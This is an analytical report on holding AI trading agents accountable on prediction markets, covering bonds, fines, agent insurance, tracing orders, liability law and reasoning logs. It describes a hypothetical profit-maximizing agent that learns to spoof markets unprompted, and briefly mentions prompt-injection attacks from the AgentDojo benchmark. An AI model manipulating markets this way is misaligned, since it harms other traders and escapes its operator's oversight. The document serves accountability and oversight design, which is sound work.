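| Candidate who bet on his own race (Kalshi) | $246 | $2,246 | 5 years | 11% |
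| Trader accused of misusing confidential information (Kalshi) | $5,398 | $20,398 | 2 years | 26% |
| Santos (Kalshi) | $17,840 | $71,356 | Permanent | 25% |
| Santos (Commodity Futures Trading Commission) | about $17,500 | about $35,000 | 3 years | 50% |

The figures for the candidate come from Willkie's *CFTC Issues Prediction Markets Enforcement Advisory* (2026). Videos on social media appeared to show the candidate placing the trades, and he admitted to Kalshi that he knew they were improper. The figures for the second trader come from Crowdfund Insider's *The Commodity Futures Trading Commission Issues Advisory on Prediction Markets*.

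Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026) describes the case in the last row, the Commission's first enforcement action for manipulating a prediction market. Santos agreed to hand back his profits and pay an equal amount as a penalty. Those terms alone deter only someone who expects at least a 50% chance of being caught. Kalshi's penalty brings the total to about $106,000, which lowers the threshold to 17%. These percentages ignore exclusion, any harm to the offender's reputation and any gain outside the market.

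In April 2026 Kalshi suspended three more political candidates for five years each. One of them, a Minnesota state senator, told Cohen (2026, *Kalshi prediction site suspends three political candidates*) that he had bet $50 because he was curious how the market worked. Kalshi fined him $539.85, according to a company statement reproduced in RecentlyHeard's *Kalshi Continues Crackdown On Political Insider Trading*. Another candidate, who stopped replying to investigators, had to pay $6,229.30. Kalshi attributes the harsher penalty to his failure to cooperate, though he had also traded in two markets.

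Nobody knows whether detection is likely enough for these fines to work. Front Office Sports' *Kalshi Bans, Fines 2 Traders Who Bet on Inside Information* reports that Kalshi said it opened 200 investigations in a year and that more than a dozen became active cases. Estimating the detection probability d would also require knowing how many offences went unnoticed. All the cases above concern people rather than programs, so they offer little guidance on how often an exchange would catch an automated offender.

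### Operators who can't pay

A fine deters only up to the amount the offender can pay. The economist Steven Shavell named this the "judgment-proof problem" in a 1986 article. Someone who could cause more harm than they can pay for has too little reason to be careful, because others bear the rest of the loss.

Suppose a small company has $15,000 and manipulates a market to earn its owner $10,000 elsewhere, out of the exchange's reach. The fine is $50,000 and the detection probability is 0.2, so the expected fine would cancel the gain if the company could pay in full. Because the company can lose at most $15,000, its expected loss is only $3,000 and the scheme gains $7,000 on average. Raising the fine to $500,000 would not change this, so the exchange would have to detect more than two thirds of such offences to make the scheme unprofitable.

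An exchange can freeze a suspect's account, as Kalshi sometimes does, which turns the balance into a makeshift bond. This works only if the offender hasn't withdrawn the money. A true bond avoids this problem because the operator deposits the money before trading, but it excludes honest operators who don't have enough.

Even a trader who can afford a $50,000 bond gives up $2,500 a year if that money could earn 5% elsewhere. An agent trading with $10,000 would need a 25% annual return to cover this, while a firm trading with $5 million would need 0.05%. Large bonds would therefore push out small traders and concentrate trading further.

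Wrong rulings cost honest traders money and raise the bond needed for deterrence. If an honest trader has a probability e of losing the bond by mistake, honesty has an expected cost of eB, so the bond deters only if (d − e)B exceeds G. With G = $10,000, d = 0.2 and e = 0.02, the bond must rise from $50,000 to about $55,600, and an honest trader's expected loss is about $1,100. An appeal that corrects mistakes reduces both the required bond and the expected loss.

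An exchange could also reduce the burden by paying interest on bonds or by matching the bond to the largest position a trader may hold. Matching works less well in thin markets, where even a small order may produce a misleading headline.

Two proposals address agents that have little or no money of their own. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that a software agent cannot be meaningfully fined and suggests it stake its reputation instead, with a permanent record of misconduct. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, would cap the total penalties an agent could owe based on its results in safety audits. Failing a spot check would lower its cap. A victim would still be paid only if someone had set the money aside.

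### Why a wrong forecast should not cost the bond

Slashing an AI forecasting agent's bond whenever its forecast turns out wrong would punish good forecasters for bad luck. It would also change which questions they trade on. Suppose an agent correctly believes that a contract priced at 60 cents has a 70% chance of paying out $1. It expects to make 10 cents by buying. If the exchange also takes 50 cents of its bond for every losing contract, the expected penalty is 15 cents, so the agent stays out and the price remains ten cents too low.

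The same agent would still buy a contract priced at 94 cents that has a 97% chance of paying out, because its expected profit is 3 cents and its expected penalty is only 1.5 cents. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from trading on the uncertain question, where its information is most valuable, but still lets it profit from trading on one that is nearly settled.

If an exchange slashes only the agents that do worse than the consensus, it gives agents a reason to agree with each other. An agent that copies the consensus can never lose its bond, but one that forecasts 70% when the consensus is 60% is slashed whenever the event doesn't happen. That is 30% of the time even if its forecast is exactly right.

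Inaccurate agents already lose money on their trades. An exchange concerned about a poor forecaster can lower that agent's position limit without treating bad forecasts as misconduct.

### Offences an exchange can define in advance

A bond works best for enforcing rules that two reviewers with the same evidence would apply the same way. Rules against several possible offences come close to this standard.

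| Offence | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Trading on an outcome the operator can influence | The operator's identity and role |
| Trading by staff of the organisation whose data settle the contract | Employment records |
| Trading with oneself through two accounts | Ownership of both accounts |
| Exceeding a limit on positions or orders | The exchange's order records |
| Changing required records after a trade | A copy or digital fingerprint made at the time |
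| Trading during a suspension | The identity behind the new account |
| Refusing to cooperate with an investigation | Requests and replies |

Kalshi has rules against the first two and the last. Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026) reproduces the first rule, which bars anyone with influence over an outcome from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Under that rule, investigators don't have to prove that a candidate who bet $50 intended to deceive anyone.

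Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that, under federal commodities rules, trading on private information is generally unlawful only if the trader deceptively obtained or used it in breach of a duty to its source. An exchange's own rules can go further and ban whole categories of people from a market without proof of such a breach.

Manipulation is harder to define with a mechanical rule. A large order followed by a quick cancellation could be an attempt to mislead or a response to news, so an automatic penalty would also punish honest market-making programs. Chaffer's proposal to slash agents for "manipulative trading" leaves this problem to whoever writes the test. A limit on cancellations would be easier to enforce, but a manipulative program could stay just under it.

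### Reputation and coming back under a new name

Exclusion costs a trader its future profits from the exchange, so it deters only traders who expect to profit there. All six models in the Prediction Arena trial lost money on Kalshi, so a ban would have saved their operators money.

A ban is also weak if the operator can open another account. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick examined communities where anyone can take a new name for free. Members cannot tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat, so they must treat all newcomers with some suspicion, which disadvantages the honest ones. An entry fee would discourage people from discarding names, as would a trusted body that issued each person only one. A refundable bond works partly like an entry fee, since an offender who forfeits it must post another to rejoin the market.

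*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that handles customers' money and gets more business as its reputation improves. In each period the agent can either provide the service honestly and earn a fee, or take part of the money and restart under a new name with little business.

At their baseline fee and theft rates, a good reputation doesn't guarantee honesty. For example, an agent that handles $100,000 per period earns $6,000 in fees (6%) and could steal $70,000 (70%). If it values a dollar next period at 95 cents today and its reputation stays constant, its future fees are worth 6,000/0.05 = $120,000, more than it could steal. At 90 cents, they are worth only $60,000, so stealing pays better even before counting what the agent could earn after a restart. If a better reputation doubled this agent's business, the advantage of stealing would double from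 $10,000 to $20,000, giving it more reason to cheat.

A stake can restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose the agent with the 90-cent valuation must stake 20% of the money it handles, and locking up that money costs 3% of the stake per period. Stealing then gains $50,000 after the forfeiture, while staying honest is worth (6,000 − 600)/0.10 = $54,000.

A stake can weaken discipline if it is expensive to maintain. Let a be the cost per period of keeping a dollar staked, and β the value today of a dollar next period. An honest agent pays a every period, for a total of a/(1 − β) in today's value, while a cheat loses the dollar once. If a is greater than 1 − β, keeping the stake costs more than losing it. With a = 0.075 and β = 0.95, each staked dollar costs an honest agent $1.50.

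The full condition also depends on how much business the agent handles. Gatta and colleagues derive it for the case where reputation changes very slowly and the agent would cheat again after a restart. A larger stake then increases temptation if a > 1 − β and

v > βv_reset/(a − (1 − β))

Here v is the agent's current volume of business and v_reset is its volume after a restart. If the maximum volume is 1 and a new identity starts at 0.01, the condition holds when v is above 0.38, for the values of a and β just given. The condition therefore affects busy, established agents and not newcomers.

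Gatta and colleagues prove that, within their model's limits, a larger stake can make cheating more tempting but never enough to make an honest agent cheat. The proof assumes that the cost of the stake never exceeds the fee, and the researchers leave open what happens if it does. They also find that an honest agent puts in less effort when the stake is larger, which is a reason to set the stake no higher than necessary.

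The model assumes that every cheat forfeits its stake, so real stakes would have to be larger to allow for missed offences. It also fits platforms that trade customers' money better than programs that trade their operators' own money on an order book. The platforms need a good reputation to attract customers, whereas other traders on an order book only care about the price a program offers.

### Insurance for an agent's customers

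Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working version of a bond that compensates an agent's users. The firm that provides the agent writes a promise a computer can check, such as never making a payment above a set limit. The firm also deposits a reserve in a smart contract and fixes the payout for a violation. A trading platform could make a similar promise about the size of its agents' bets.

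Each time the agent acts, software records the action and sends the user a signed digital fingerprint of the records. If anyone later alters the records, they will no longer match the fingerprint. A user who suspects a violation files a claim with a small bond, and the contract sets aside the payout. The provider then has three days to send its records to an independent verifier. If the records show a violation, or are missing or altered, the user receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the user's bond.

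Hua and colleagues tested the system on three sets of general agent tasks, none of which involved trading. It detected 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained a violation and raised false alarms on 6.7% of the runs without one. When they changed the software to record permissions and other relevant facts more fully, the detection rate rose to 79.8% and the false alarm rate to 7.4%.

One test, AgentDojo, raises the overall detection rates. It supplied 427 of the 709 violations, all of them successful attacks in which outsiders planted malicious instructions. The researchers could write promises against these known attacks, such as a ban on sending a particular phishing link, and the system caught more than 90% of the attacks. On the other two tests combined, it caught 18% of violations with the original records and 59% with the fuller ones. Language models supplied the answers used to score those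 two tests, and human reviewers agreed with them on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

Under the earlier formula, an offence worth $10,000 would require a penalty of about $16,000 at a detection rate of 63.6% and about $54,000 at 18%. Both figures assume that a user files a claim every time.

The system covers only rules that a program can check from the recorded actions. It could enforce "never put more than 15% of the account into one market" but not "invest prudently". It also relies on an honest verifier and on a provider that installs the recording software correctly. Customers might trick an agent into a violation to collect the payout. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to trick it.

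A provider can also empty its own reserve by posing as a customer, triggering a violation and collecting the payout before real customers file their claims. Hua and colleagues reply that this would be visible on the blockchain and that the provider would lose its reputation, but neither would deter much if the provider can reopen under another name.

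## Tracing a trade to an operator and assigning legal responsibility

To penalize anyone for an automated trader's conduct, an exchange must first identify who runs the program and then establish a legal basis for holding that operator responsible. It may know whose account placed a misleading order and still be unable to show that the owner broke any rule.

### From an order to a person

On an exchange such as Kalshi, a program sends orders through an API, which lets software trade without using the website. Each order includes proof that the sender holds an access key, a secret code tied to one account. The exchange can use the key to trace the order to the account and to a customer whose identity it has checked.

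The customer whose key was used to place a trade is not always the operator. A thief may have the key, or the customer may have given it to a company that trades for customers. A platform may also host the operator's agent, and a developer may supply its language model. Identifying each of these parties requires different records.

| Link | Exchange that verifies customers | Blockchain market without identity checks | How the link can break |
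|---|---|---|---|
| Order to account | Access key | Signature made with the wallet's private key | Someone steals or shares the key |
| Account to person | Identity documents and bank details | Nothing on the blockchain itself | Shell company, borrowed identity or extra wallets |
| Person to program | Contracts and server logs | Contracts and server logs, once someone has found the person | An outside firm runs the program |
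| Program to model | The developer's usage logs | The developer's usage logs | The operator runs a downloaded model on its own computer |

On Polymarket's offshore platform, investigators can usually trace a trade only as far as a wallet. A wallet consists of a private key, which signs trades, and a public address, which receives money. The signature proves that someone with the key approved the trade, but does not identify that person. Patterns in the trades can suggest that several wallets have one owner, but investigators usually get a name only when money passes through a business that checks identity, such as a cryptocurrency exchange.

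Anyone can follow a Polymarket address from trade to trade on the blockchain, whereas only Kalshi and its regulator can see which Kalshi trades came from the same account. A researcher looking for suspicious patterns would therefore often prefer Polymarket's records, although a court that needs a defendant would prefer Kalshi's.

Verified accounts can also be misleading. If fifty customers rent the same agent from one company, the exchange sees fifty people who appear to agree. A customer who runs five different agents through a single account looks like one erratic trader. Exchanges could reduce this confusion between agents by requiring a separate access key for each one.

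### The American reporting rule

On 23 November 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved a rule on how exchanges report event contracts. Its press release, republished in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts* (2026), calls this an "alternate framework" for fully collateralized contracts, for which traders deposit in advance the most they can lose. Since 2017 exchanges had relied on letters in which Commission staff agreed not to enforce the usual reporting rules.

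Under the old rules, an exchange had to give the Commission data identifying a trader only if it kept such data. The Commission explained that trades used to pass through brokers, who had their own reporting duties, according to Breen in *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*. Many event-contract traders now deal with the exchange directly. The final rule requires exchanges to collect identity data, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*.

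Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* sets out the details of the version that the Commission proposed in July 2026. The final rule may differ on any of these points:

- **Customer details.** The exchange collects every customer's name, physical address, email address, phone number, occupation and employer. It also collects the names of guarantors and of anyone with a financial interest of 10% or more in the account or the trader.
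- **Retention.** The exchange keeps these details for the life of the contract and at least five years afterwards.
- **Large traders.** Additional reports cover accounts that reach 125,000 contracts, or $125,000 in notional value, in either position size or trading volume.
- **Public data.** The exchange publishes the time, contract, quantity and price of each trade as soon as is technologically practicable, and keeps the data on its website for at least a year.

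An employer's name would help an exchange spot someone betting on a figure that their own office publishes. The ownership details are less reliable. A firm with ten equal owners would have to name all of them, but a firm with eleven would not have to name any, because each would hold only 9.1%. The list also identifies who profits from an account more reliably than who controls the software, since an engineer who chose the model and wrote its instructions might own no part of the firm.

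The large-trader threshold would miss most small agents. An agent that spent $10,000 on contracts at 60 cents each would hold about 16,700. It would reach the threshold of 125,000 contracts only if the price were 8 cents or less. A market-making program could cross the volume threshold with much less money by buying and selling the same contracts repeatedly.

The final rule takes effect in stages. National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* gives the first compliance date as 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, which is 29 January 2027 according to Tupikova's article. A second group of requirements starts on 26 July 2027, the earliest date the proposal gave for large-trader reports. One more requirement starts 12 months after publication. The Commission also issued a guidebook on the trader-identifying information that exchanges must report.

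The rule covers exchanges that the Commission regulates, including Polymarket's separate American exchange. If one person trades similar contracts on that exchange and on Kalshi, the Commission should be able to connect the accounts. It will not have the records to do this for a wallet on Polymarket's offshore platform.

A further proposal, from 3 December 2026, may strengthen the link between accounts and people. The Block reports that it covers customer protection and gaps in money-laundering controls where people trade without a broker, directly through the clearing house, which holds traders' money and pays the winners. Brokers in American futures markets already have to verify their customers, so closing the gaps could mean similar checks for people who trade directly. The public has 60 days to comment, and the Commission could still change or drop the proposal.

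### Labels for automated orders

An exchange that knows a customer's name and employer still doesn't know whether the customer or a program placed an order. The Commission's new rule does not appear to fix this. Neither Seward & Kissel nor Breen mentions a label for automated orders when describing the proposed rule, and National Law Review mentions none when describing the final version.

In 2015 the Commission proposed registering some automated futures traders and requiring them to keep their source code available for inspection. It withdrew the plan in 2020, after trading firms objected strongly to the source code provision. Exchanges can still require traders to label automated orders. CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges, requires each electronic order to show whether a person or an automated system generated it.

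The European Union's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, have the most developed system for tracing automated trades. They define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. A trading venue must make its members flag such orders. The order records also carry one code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm that executed it. An algorithm keeps the same code over time, so an investigator can find all its orders from a given month and ask the firm who was in charge of it. Firms must also test their algorithms and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

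These duties fall on regulated investment firms, but many AI forecasting agents belong to private individuals. India's securities regulator issued rules for retail algorithmic trading in 2025. Orders that retail customers' algorithms send through a broker must carry an identifier from the exchange, and anyone who sells a strategy whose logic the customer cannot see must register as a research analyst. These rules more closely fit the situation of someone who rents a trading agent from a start-up.

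A prediction market that copied either system would need to add the language model's version to the label, because an operator can replace the model and leave the rest of the program unchanged. It would also have to decide how to label an order that an agent suggests and a person approves with one click. Operators supply the labels themselves, so a dishonest one can leave them out. The exchange can catch some false labels from timing alone, since no person can type fifty orders in a second. A false label is also much easier to prove than an intention to deceive, so it is a suitable offence for a bond to cover.

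### When nobody intended the manipulation

Suppose an agent has $10,000 in cash and 5,000 YES contracts, and its only instruction is to maximize profit. The highest offer to buy is 50 cents. The agent places an order to buy 20,000 contracts at 49 cents, which ties up $9,800. Other programs respond to the apparent strong demand by raising their offers to 54 cents. The agent sells them its 5,000 contracts, receives $200 more than it would have at 50 cents, and cancels the large order. When the price falls back, it buys the contracts again and repeats the sequence. After 40 rounds it has made about $8,000, ignoring fees.

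Traders call this spoofing, and an agent can do it without being programmed to. An agent that adjusts its strategy by trial and error could learn that prices rise after it places a large order. A language model could have learned the technique from its training data, or could record in its notes that it sold at a better price after placing its last large order.

The US Commodity Exchange Act prohibits spoofing, which it defines as placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The definition depends on intent because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders.

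In earlier cases involving software, prosecutors found evidence of intent in what a person had asked for. Michael Coscia, the first trader convicted of spoofing at a criminal trial, had hired a programmer to build his system, and the programmer testified that Coscia wanted large orders that would work as decoys. An operator who asks an agent only to maximize profit has made no such revealing request, since every trader wants profit.

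The Act treats what an employee or agent does on the job as the act of the employer, so a firm can be liable for a trader's spoofing even if it never told the trader to spoof. This standard way of attributing conduct fits software badly because a program is not a person in law. A human trader has their own intent, which can be attributed to the firm, but a court might find that a program has no intent to attribute to its operator.

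A separate part of the Act covers deceptive schemes that a trader carries out recklessly, which roughly means with an extreme departure from ordinary care. An operator who gave an untested agent a large account and never looked at its orders might count as reckless, but one who tested the agent, found nothing wrong and checked it every week probably would not.

### Who should answer for the agent

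For now, most people in the industry seem to assume that the operator is responsible. In *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*, Mavrou quotes Rodrigo Coelho, who runs the software company Edge & Node, as calling this "the current legal default". Daud Jawad, a security engineer at Fortra, called responsibility a grey area and said that several parties usually share it. Neither opinion is legally binding, and the answer depends on which standard lawmakers choose.

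Keeping the present standard of intent or recklessness would treat operators like other traders and spare those who caused harm by honest accident. It would also keep small operators in the market, since they would not have to fear ruin from a program's unexpected behaviour. But it rewards operators for not checking what their programs do.

Suppose reviewing an agent's cancelled orders costs $1,000 a month and reduces the monthly chance of a $20,000 harm to other traders from 10% to 2%. The review then reduces the expected harm from $2,000 to $400 a month, which is $1,600 less harm for $1,000. But an operator who is liable only for what it knew has no financial reason to pay for the review. The review could hurt the operator, because finding a problem removes its best defence, that it didn't know.

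**Failure to supervise.** Lawmakers could instead punish operators who fail to take specified precautions, whatever they knew. These might include testing before launch, a limit on order size, regular review of cancellations and a way to shut the agent down. Investigators could then look at what the operator did, which is easier to establish than what it knew or intended. This approach would cover the kind of neglect seen in an incident from Mavrou's article, in which two AI agents spent 11 days asking each other for clarification and ran up more than $47,000 in charges before anyone stopped them.

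Coelho warns that a limit inside the agent's own software may fail because of the same bug that causes the overspending. A supervision rule should therefore require limits that the agent cannot change, such as a cap set at the exchange. But operators may do only what the rule requires, and those who comply are not liable for any remaining harm. American supervision duties also apply mainly to firms registered with the Commission, and WilmerHale's *Want To Get Into CFTC-Regulated Event Contract Markets* explains that registration depends on a party's role in the market. These duties would usually not cover people who use an agent to trade their own money, so covering them would take a new rule.

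Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm its agent causes, however careful the operator was. In the example, the operator would buy the $1,000 review without being told to, because it saves $1,600 in expected payments. The operator would also bear the remaining $400, which gives it a reason to run fewer agents if they earn less than the harm they cause. Investigators would not need to work out why a language model placed an order.

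Strict liability makes it hard to decide what counts as harm. A definition of spoofing without intent would also cover honest market makers, so the standard would have to describe a misleading effect instead. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation similarly covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal, and regulators can generally impose administrative penalties without proving intent. Traders can defend themselves by showing that they had a legitimate reason for the order and complied with accepted market practice. Strict liability also has little effect on an operator who cannot pay.

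**Duties on the exchange.** An exchange sees every order on its own market and can block an account within seconds, while a victim may never learn why the price moved. It makes sense, then, to require exchanges to look for spoofing and act on what they find. But exchanges earn fees from trading volume, so they have a reason to be lenient with busy accounts. They also cannot see whether the agent is profiting from a related position elsewhere.

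**Duties on the model developer.** A developer can correct a harmful tendency in a model for all its customers at once. But the developer of a general-purpose model does not see the order book or the trading account, and may not know that anyone is using the model to trade. The developer also cannot switch off a model that people can download. Prosecutors have struggled to hold developers liable even for purpose-built software. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote a custom program for Navinder Sarao, a trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and the government dropped the case. The argument for liability is much stronger when a company sells a finished trading agent, advertises its profits and keeps selling it after customers report spoofing.

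For the profit-maximizing agent, the choice of standard matters most before anyone notices the problem. Suppose the exchange warns the operator after the agent has made its $8,000, and the operator leaves it running.

| Standard | Liability for the first $8,000 | Liability for trades after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or recklessness | Unlikely, unless the operator ignored an obvious risk | Likely, because the operator knew |
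| Failure to supervise | Only if the operator skipped required precautions | Very likely |
| Strict liability | Yes, if the orders gave a misleading signal | Yes |
| Duties on the exchange | The exchange, if its surveillance was inadequate | The exchange, if it did not block the account |
| Duties on the developer | The developer, if it knew of the tendency and sold the agent for trading | The developer, if it also received the warning and did nothing |

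An operator should probably have to hand back the $8,000 even if it was not at fault, since it has no good claim to money made by misleading other traders. Fines and bans could depend on whether it was reckless or supervised its agent poorly. An operator would then gain nothing by staying ignorant of what its agent does, and a careful one would lose only the agent's improper profits.

### An agent with its own registered capital

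All of these standards depend on someone being able to find a responsible person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) considers an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it manipulates a market, there is nobody to sue. The paper suggests giving such an agent limited legal personhood, so that a court could seize its operating capital or order its software to stop. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can divide up as it finds useful, so nobody would have to decide whether the agent is conscious.

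They take maritime law as their model. Ships can do great damage, and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts allow a claim against the ship itself. If the owner does not come forward and pay, the court can sell the ship.

For a trading agent, the process could start with a registration number and a deposit held by a custodian who obeys court orders. The exchange would accept orders only from registered agents and would freeze the deposit when someone made a credible claim. The custodian is essential because a court could not enforce an award to victims if the capital were in an ordinary blockchain wallet and only the agent had the key.

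A ship is also much easier to hold than a program. It must eventually enter a port, and seizing it stops it from sailing. Someone with a copy of an agent's software can restart it on another server within minutes. Enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on the deposit rather than on seizing the software.

The main objection is that the scheme could protect owners who are easy to find. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose an operator registers ten agents with $5,000 each and withdraws their profits every week. One of them causes $40,000 of harm. If each agent is liable only for its own debts, the victims share $5,000, and the operator keeps the other nine agents and everything it has withdrawn.

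An American maritime statute of 1851 lets a shipowner who had no knowledge of the fault behind an accident limit its liability to the value of the ship afterward, plus the freight it was due to earn. After the Titanic sank, its owner used the statute to argue that it owed less than $100,000, because little remained of the ship except some lifeboats. The owners of trading agents could make the same argument, and those who had paid the least attention to their agents would have the strongest case.

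Lawmakers could require a deposit without letting it limit the operator's liability. Victims would collect from the deposit first and then from the operator, including any profits the operator had withdrawn. They would be limited to the deposit only when the agent had no identifiable owner, and Leibo and colleagues mainly have such agents in mind. Alternatively, an exchange could refuse ownerless agents, which would be simpler than creating a new kind of legal person but would push these agents towards markets that require neither a name nor a deposit.

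## Reasoning records: what they can prove and what they cannot

Knowing who runs a program doesn't explain why it traded. An order to buy 400 YES contracts looks the same whether the agent had good information, misread the question or was trying to mislead other traders. AI forecasting agents write out their reasons, so an operator can keep a reasoning record, a dated log of the evidence, probability and reasons behind a trade.

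### What a record should contain

This invented record covers a single trade on 27 June.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the state transport bill be enacted by 30 June? |
| Settlement rule, copied from the exchange | Pays $1 if the bill has become law by 11:59 p.m. on 30 June. |
| Rule in the agent's words | Pays if both chambers pass the bill by 30 June. |
| Sources | Senate calendar, retrieved 14:02: final vote on 29 June. News article, retrieved 14:05: the majority leader has the votes. Guide to the legislature, retrieved 14:06: the governor has ten days to sign a bill. |
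| Probability before seeing the price | 92% |
| Market price | 56 cents at 14:09 |
| Probability after seeing the price | 88% |
| Reasons | The House has passed the bill and the Senate leader has the votes. The market has been slow to react. |
| Order | Buy 400 YES at 56 cents, 14:10 |
| Model version | Forecaster 3.2, build of 4 May |
| Operator's instructions | Maximize profit. Trade if your estimate is at least 10 points from the price. Spend at most $250 per market. |

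A reviewer would start by comparing the exchange's rule with the agent's version of it. The rule requires the bill to become law by 30 June, which requires the governor's signature, but the agent considered only the votes in the two chambers. None of its reasons mentions the governor, which confirms the mistake. The agent had retrieved a page about the ten-day signing period but did not use it.

Suppose the governor has a 20% chance of signing by the deadline if the Senate passes the bill. The contract then has a 0.92 × 0.20 = 18.4% chance of paying out. The agent paid $224 for contracts worth about $74, an expected loss of $150. If the governor signed on 30 June, the agent would make $176, and a reviewer who looked only at profits would miss the error. With the record, the operator can find the error whether the trade wins or loses, and check the agent's other trades on whether bills will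 become law.

The two probabilities show that the agent gave little weight to the market. It started 36 points above the price and moved only 4 points towards it. Such a large gap should have prompted it to reread the rule.

An agent with web search may see market odds before it makes its first estimate. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, with and without web search. The models mentioned betting odds or markets in their explanations 60 percentage points more often when they could search. A reviewer therefore needs the search results themselves to check that an estimate was independent of the price.

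A note that search was switched on also does not show that the model used it. The models in the World Cup test used search for only 84.5% of the forecasts where it was available, and one model used it for 48.4%. The operator should also save a copy of each page, because websites change. Storing the text is cheap, since search added an average of 22,306 tokens of input per forecast, or roughly 100 kilobytes.

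### Fixing a record in time without revealing it

An operator could write a convincing explanation after the event and backdate it. Publishing the record at the time of the trade would prevent this, but would also reveal the agent's research to its competitors. The operator can instead publish only a cryptographic hash of the record, which is a short code calculated from its text. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code whatever the length of the text, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a text from its hash or to find two texts with the same hash.

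The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent finishes its record and adds a long random number to it.
2. It calculates the hash and sends it to the exchange with the order. The exchange publishes the hash and the time it arrived.
3. After settlement, the operator publishes the record and the random number.
4. Anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

A random number hashed with the record stops competitors from guessing the contents. If a record contained only YES or NO and a whole-number probability from 1% to 99%, there would be 198 possible texts. A competitor could hash them all in less than a second and see which one matched the published hash.

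A matching hash proves that the text existed when the exchange received the order and hasn't changed since, but not that its contents are true. The operator could have invented the retrieval times or written a respectable explanation for a trade it made for another reason.

A hash also doesn't show how many other records the operator made. Suppose an operator publishes hashes for two records on each of ten questions, one predicting YES and one predicting NO. It later reveals only the ten correct records. Each one matches its hash, so the operator appears to have predicted all ten questions correctly.

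An exchange can prevent this by accepting exactly one hash per order and treating any record the operator fails to reveal as a violation. An operator with two accounts could still bet on both sides and publicize only the winning account, so the exchange also needs identity checks. The exchange cannot tell from a hash whether the operator ran the agent twenty times in private and submitted only the answer it liked best.

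### Signed logs and trusted hardware

The model's developer could digitally sign each response, together with the prompt, the model version and the time, using a secret key. Anyone could then use the matching public key to check that the operator hadn't altered the response or invented it. If each log entry also includes the hash of the previous one, deleting an entry from the middle leaves a hash that doesn't match the entry before it. The operator could still ignore the response and place a different order.

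Trusted hardware can link the response to the order. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot read or change. The chip signs a statement identifying the program. If that program passes the model's decisions straight to the exchange, a reviewer can be fairly sure that nobody replaced the order on the way.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains open |
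|---|---|---|
| Hash | The text existed by a certain time and hasn't changed | Who or what wrote it, and whether it led to the trade |
| Response signed by the developer | A particular model version gave this response to this prompt | Whether the operator discarded other responses or ignored this one |
| Signed statement from trusted hardware | A known program turned the response into the order | Whether the program's information was accurate |

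Trusted hardware also depends on the chip manufacturer, and security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. Even valid signatures don't show that the model's written reasons describe how it reached its answer.

### What tournaments and trading trials keep

Metaculus has required reasons from bots since its first AI forecasting tournament in 2024. A forecast counted only if the bot also posted its rationale as a private note, which Metaculus made public after the question closed. Bots posted the notes on Metaculus's own website, so it could confirm when each one arrived. No hash was needed as long as people trusted Metaculus.

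The organisers did not score the reasons, so a thin explanation satisfied the rule as well as a careful one. They also let prize winners describe their bots in general terms instead of handing over the code, to attract developers who wanted to keep their prompts and designs private.

Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* still required a comment explaining each forecast, and developers also had to let staff inspect their code. Each user could enter only one bot for prizes, and no person could help make the forecasts. These rules address some of the problems that a hash does not solve. Limiting users to one bot makes it harder to enter opposite forecasts, and staff who inspect the code can see whether the program writes its comment before or after choosing a probability. For summer 2026, Metaculus (2026) also required developers to complete a survey about their bots to qualify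 for prizes.

Schröder and colleagues kept a fuller record. For each World Cup forecast, they stored the exact prompt, the raw response, a short rationale, any observed tool use, and the scheduled and actual request times. They recorded the exact model version as well as the name they had requested, because a developer can change the model behind a name. They also kept failed responses, which makes it harder to hide bad results. They hashed the archive only after the results were known, so the hashes can reveal later changes, but outsiders have to trust the stored times as evidence that the forecasts came before the matches.

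Trading trials have kept similar logs. In Prediction Arena, Zhang and colleagues saved the models' reasoning, web searches, notes and tool calls from every cycle. They told the models to check which outcome would pay each side of a contract, the step that the agent in the invented record got wrong. But the models did not have to give reasons with an order, so a reviewer might have to work out which part of a long transcript related to which trade.

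Arora and Malpani logged every message, tool call and result in their replay of Kalshi markets so that others could repeat a run exactly. They also published the agent's full instructions, which a firm with a profitable strategy would probably refuse to do.

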